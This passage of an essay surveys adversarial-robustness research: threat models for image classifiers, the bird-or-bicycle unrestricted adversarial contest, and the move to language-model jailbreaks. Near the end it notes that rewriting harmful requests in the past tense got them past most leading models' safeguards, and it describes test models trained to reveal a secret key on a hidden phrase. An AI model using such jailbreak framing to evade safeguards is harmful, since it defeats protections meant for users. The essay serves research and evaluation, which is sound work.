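- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything at all, like a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

One of their scenarios is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate's changes to the video must preserve the match. But the viewers also want the stream to get past the filter, so they will tolerate cropping or a wide border. Real pirates already use these methods, and some film a television screen.

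In another scenario, a group of people are banned from an area, and cameras check every visitor's face against a list of them. The guards don't know the banned people by sight, but they make sure faces are visible and watch for odd behaviour. Any member of the group may try to enter, in any disguise that passes for a real face. The disguised face doesn't have to resemble any original image.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need an indistinguishable perturbation, and did not find one. An invisible change may help an attacker go unnoticed for longer, but an attacker who can't find such a change can still make a visible one or start from a different image.

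They are especially critical of the field's favourite example, the stop sign. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag on it, with no knowledge of machine learning. Covering it with a picture of another sign lets the attacker choose which sign the car detects, as in a targeted attack. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs also blow down in the wind.

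Five years later, artists who use Glaze provided a better example of people who need small changes, since large ones would spoil their work. But the usual roles are reversed in this case, so a model that resisted small changes would help the imitator.

### An attack that changes nothing

The test-set attack is the simplest that Gilmer and colleagues describe. The attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences, including adversarial training, make this attack easier because they reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

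Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point, and the paper includes his view. He argued that it also matters how easily an attacker can find an error, repeat it and use it on other models. A single gradient step finds errors in most undefended networks very reliably, even though the images it produces are a tiny fraction of all possible images. He suggested choosing a model according to how often it is likely to face an attacker.

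Suppose a share q of all images come from attackers who use projected gradient descent within the usual budget. By Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures, an undefended network and their adversarially trained one are equally accurate when

95.2 · (1 − q) + 3.5 · q = 87.3 · (1 − q) + 45.8 · q

which gives a q of about 16%. If fewer images than that come from attackers, the undefended network makes fewer mistakes overall. The paper reports a similar threshold of 7.1% for another defence. These thresholds treat all errors as equally costly. If an attacker's errors do more harm than accidental ones, the defence is worth having at a lower share.

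### The case for a narrow problem

According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who proposed the small-change test in 2014 meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped its solutions would carry over to harder problems. Goodfellow was an author of both the 2014 paper and Gilmer and colleagues' paper. The test is easy to score because nobody has to check what the altered images show, whereas people had to check Song and colleagues' generated digits.

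There is also a logical argument for starting with small changes. An attacker who may submit any image may also submit a slightly altered photograph, so a model fooled by slight alterations is not robust to unrestricted attacks either. In *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore call resistance to small changes a "necessary" but "not sufficient" condition for robustness.

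A filter for pirated streams must resist small changes to be secure against every possible attacker, but not necessarily to stop pirates, who may have no access to the filter's gradients and no interest in them. The filter could block every cropped or re-filmed stream and still fail a test of resistance to small changes.

Robustness to small changes was also easier to define than to measure. Finding the worst small change to an image is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Researchers therefore rely on attacks that may miss the worst change. By mid-2018, Gilmer and colleagues could point to 18 defences that later attacks had shown to be less robust than claimed. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues put the number at more than 50.

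Gilmer and colleagues also tested whether a defence against small changes would work against other kinds of change. They attacked Madry and colleagues' MNIST network, the best defence on that task, by changing the background freely while leaving alone every pixel within two steps of a bright part of the digit. The digits remained readable, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, needed no knowledge of the network and typically found an error within six tries.

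The test is harsh because MNIST digits have plain black backgrounds, so the network had never needed to ignore clutter. Still, it shows that robustness to small changes did not protect this network from simple visible ones. Some of the later billion-parameter ImageNet network's robustness did transfer to L1 and L2 attacks, but those attacks also limit the size of the perturbation.

### A contest with no limit on the change

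*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, September 2018) announced a contest with no limit on how much an attacker could change an image. The task was to tell birds from bicycles, which people find very easy but no known classifier could do reliably against an attacker.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes rules for a contest between defenders and attackers. A defender submits a model that labels each picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. The model must correctly label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures, which prevents it from always abstaining, but it may abstain on any picture from an attacker. Attackers get the model's code and weights, and may submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, including new photographs, composites and generated images.

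At least three people check each picture, and all of them must be certain that it shows one of the two and not the other. The object must be real, complete and unobstructed, so fooling images and drawings don't count. If the model then confidently gives the wrong answer, even once, the attacker has broken the defence and wins a small prize. The first defence to survive for 90 days wins half the total prize money.

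This is a very strict standard. Suppose a model makes a confident error on one in every 1,000 pictures that attackers send. The rules allow each team ten pictures a day, or 900 in 90 days. The chance that the model makes no confident errors on 900 pictures from one team is 0.999⁹⁰⁰, or about 41%. With ten such teams, the chance falls to about 1 in 8,000.

Before the main contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. One tried many rotations and shifts of each picture. Another, SPSA, estimated the gradient from the model's outputs and made small L-infinity changes. The boundary attack used only the model's decisions to look for small L2 changes. The table gives accuracies from the contest's page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, at 80% coverage, meaning that the model answers for 80% of the pictures and abstains on the rest.

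| Model | Date | Ordinary pictures | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRADESv2 | January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Undefended ResNet, trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Undefended ResNet, trained on birds and bicycles | October 2018 | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |

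The winning entry came from Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato. Its name suggests that it used the technique in Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Linearization*, which was designed for small L-infinity changes. So work on resisting small changes probably helped here, but two of the three attacks also used small changes, and one undefended network already withstood most of the rotations. On a version of the warm-up with two kinds of digit, a small network trained with Madry and colleagues' method got every rotated or shifted image wrong.

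Brown and colleagues had warned that a defence could beat the warm-up without being robust. They built such a defence, which added random noise to each picture and rounded the model's scores to 0 or 1. It stopped both pixel attacks completely, but only by hiding the information those attacks needed. A perfect warm-up score was therefore only a reason to start the real contest.

The main phase of the contest seems never to have started. In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were checking the winning entry and preparing the full version, according to a copy of their page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The project's code last changed on 17 September 2020, according to a Good First Issue record from December 2025. The contest's page still describes the main phase as a future event and gives no reason for the delay.

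As a result, nobody knows how the winning model would have done against attackers who could send any picture. The contest's end is not evidence that the goal was out of reach. But its rules required paid labellers, a review board and an appeals process, while a leaderboard for small changes needs mainly computing time. Researchers returned to unrestricted attacks in a later competition, described in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021).

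### From toy problems to language models

By 2025 much of the field had moved on to large language models. The best-known attack on them is the jailbreak, a text that gets a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. Rando and colleagues argue that progress was slow even on resisting small image changes, a problem they consider largely unsolved, and that the new problems are worse in three ways.

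Jailbreaks are harder to define than adversarial images, because a wrong label is a clear failure but "harmful" has no formal definition. An image attack must also keep the cat in the picture, since a classifier would be right to answer "dog" if a dog had replaced it. A jailbreak has no such limit and may use any text, because the harmful answer would be wrong whatever the question.

Adversarial problems are harder to solve for language models than for image classifiers. An attacker can use the gradient to brighten a pixel slightly, but can change text only by swapping one word for another. Rando and colleagues cite evidence from 2024 that people still found better jailbreaks than automatic methods did. Schwinn and colleagues explain that the weakness of automatic attacks makes defences difficult to test. If an image classifier survives an attack with no limit on the change, the attack must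 be faulty, because the attacker could have substituted another picture. Automatic attacks on language models often fail even without limits, so their failure is much weaker evidence that a defence works.

Finally, the results are harder to evaluate. Researchers usually use another language model to classify answers as harmful or harmless, and some of its classifications are wrong. Companies also change their models without notice, so other researchers can't repeat the test. Tests of targeted images on commercial multimodal models have had the same problems.

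The problem of making image classifiers resist small changes still seems largely unsolved, though there has been some progress. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 30 percentage points, and researchers could show this only because they had agreed on a precise test. But even the leading network still gets about one picture in four wrong under attack, in a task with only ten classes.

Rando and colleagues also give the opposing view, that progress looks slower because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. Newer language models are harder to attack, but Rando and colleagues reply that this is progress against typical attacks and that worst-case robustness has barely improved.

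### What should researchers measure instead?

Rando and colleagues accept two reasons for this research, protecting real systems and understanding how models fail, and ask researchers to state which one motivates each paper. The small-change problem served the second purpose better, because the relabelling experiments on useful features and the proof behind randomised smoothing both depend on a precise limit on the perturbation. There is little evidence that it served the first, because the tests measured resistance to attacks by researchers, not by pirates or fraudsters.

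Some funders had a broader aim. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended $330,000 for work on adversarial robustness at UC Berkeley "as a means to improve AI safety". Catherine Olsson, one of the grant's investigators, also helped organise the bird-or-bicycle contest, which required models never to make a confident mistake. A model that met this requirement would be safer against accidents as well as attackers.

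Schwinn and colleagues want research on language models to return to narrow problems while work on the full problem continues. They blame the earlier lack of progress on researchers who chased better benchmark numbers without testing their defences rigorously. One narrow test could check whether a model uses slurs when explicitly instructed to, which is much easier to detect than harm in general. For another, researchers could train a model to reveal a secret key only in response to a hidden phrase. The attacker's goal would then be exact, and the designers would know that a successful attack exists. Schwinn and colleagues also call for public leaderboards and for tests on open models that don't change.

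When a targeted attack has an exact target, researchers can measure its success without judging the meaning of the output. Malik and colleagues, for example, could count how often LLaVA produced a caption they had chosen.

Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that simpler tests could widen the gap between research and real threats, as happened with images. Defences that did well against small perturbations could still fail when an attacker changed the colours or added a patch. People discovered that rewriting a harmful request in the past tense got it past the safeguards of most leading language models at the time. Automatic attacks had not found this weakness, and a benchmark built around slurs or a secret key would probably have missed it too.
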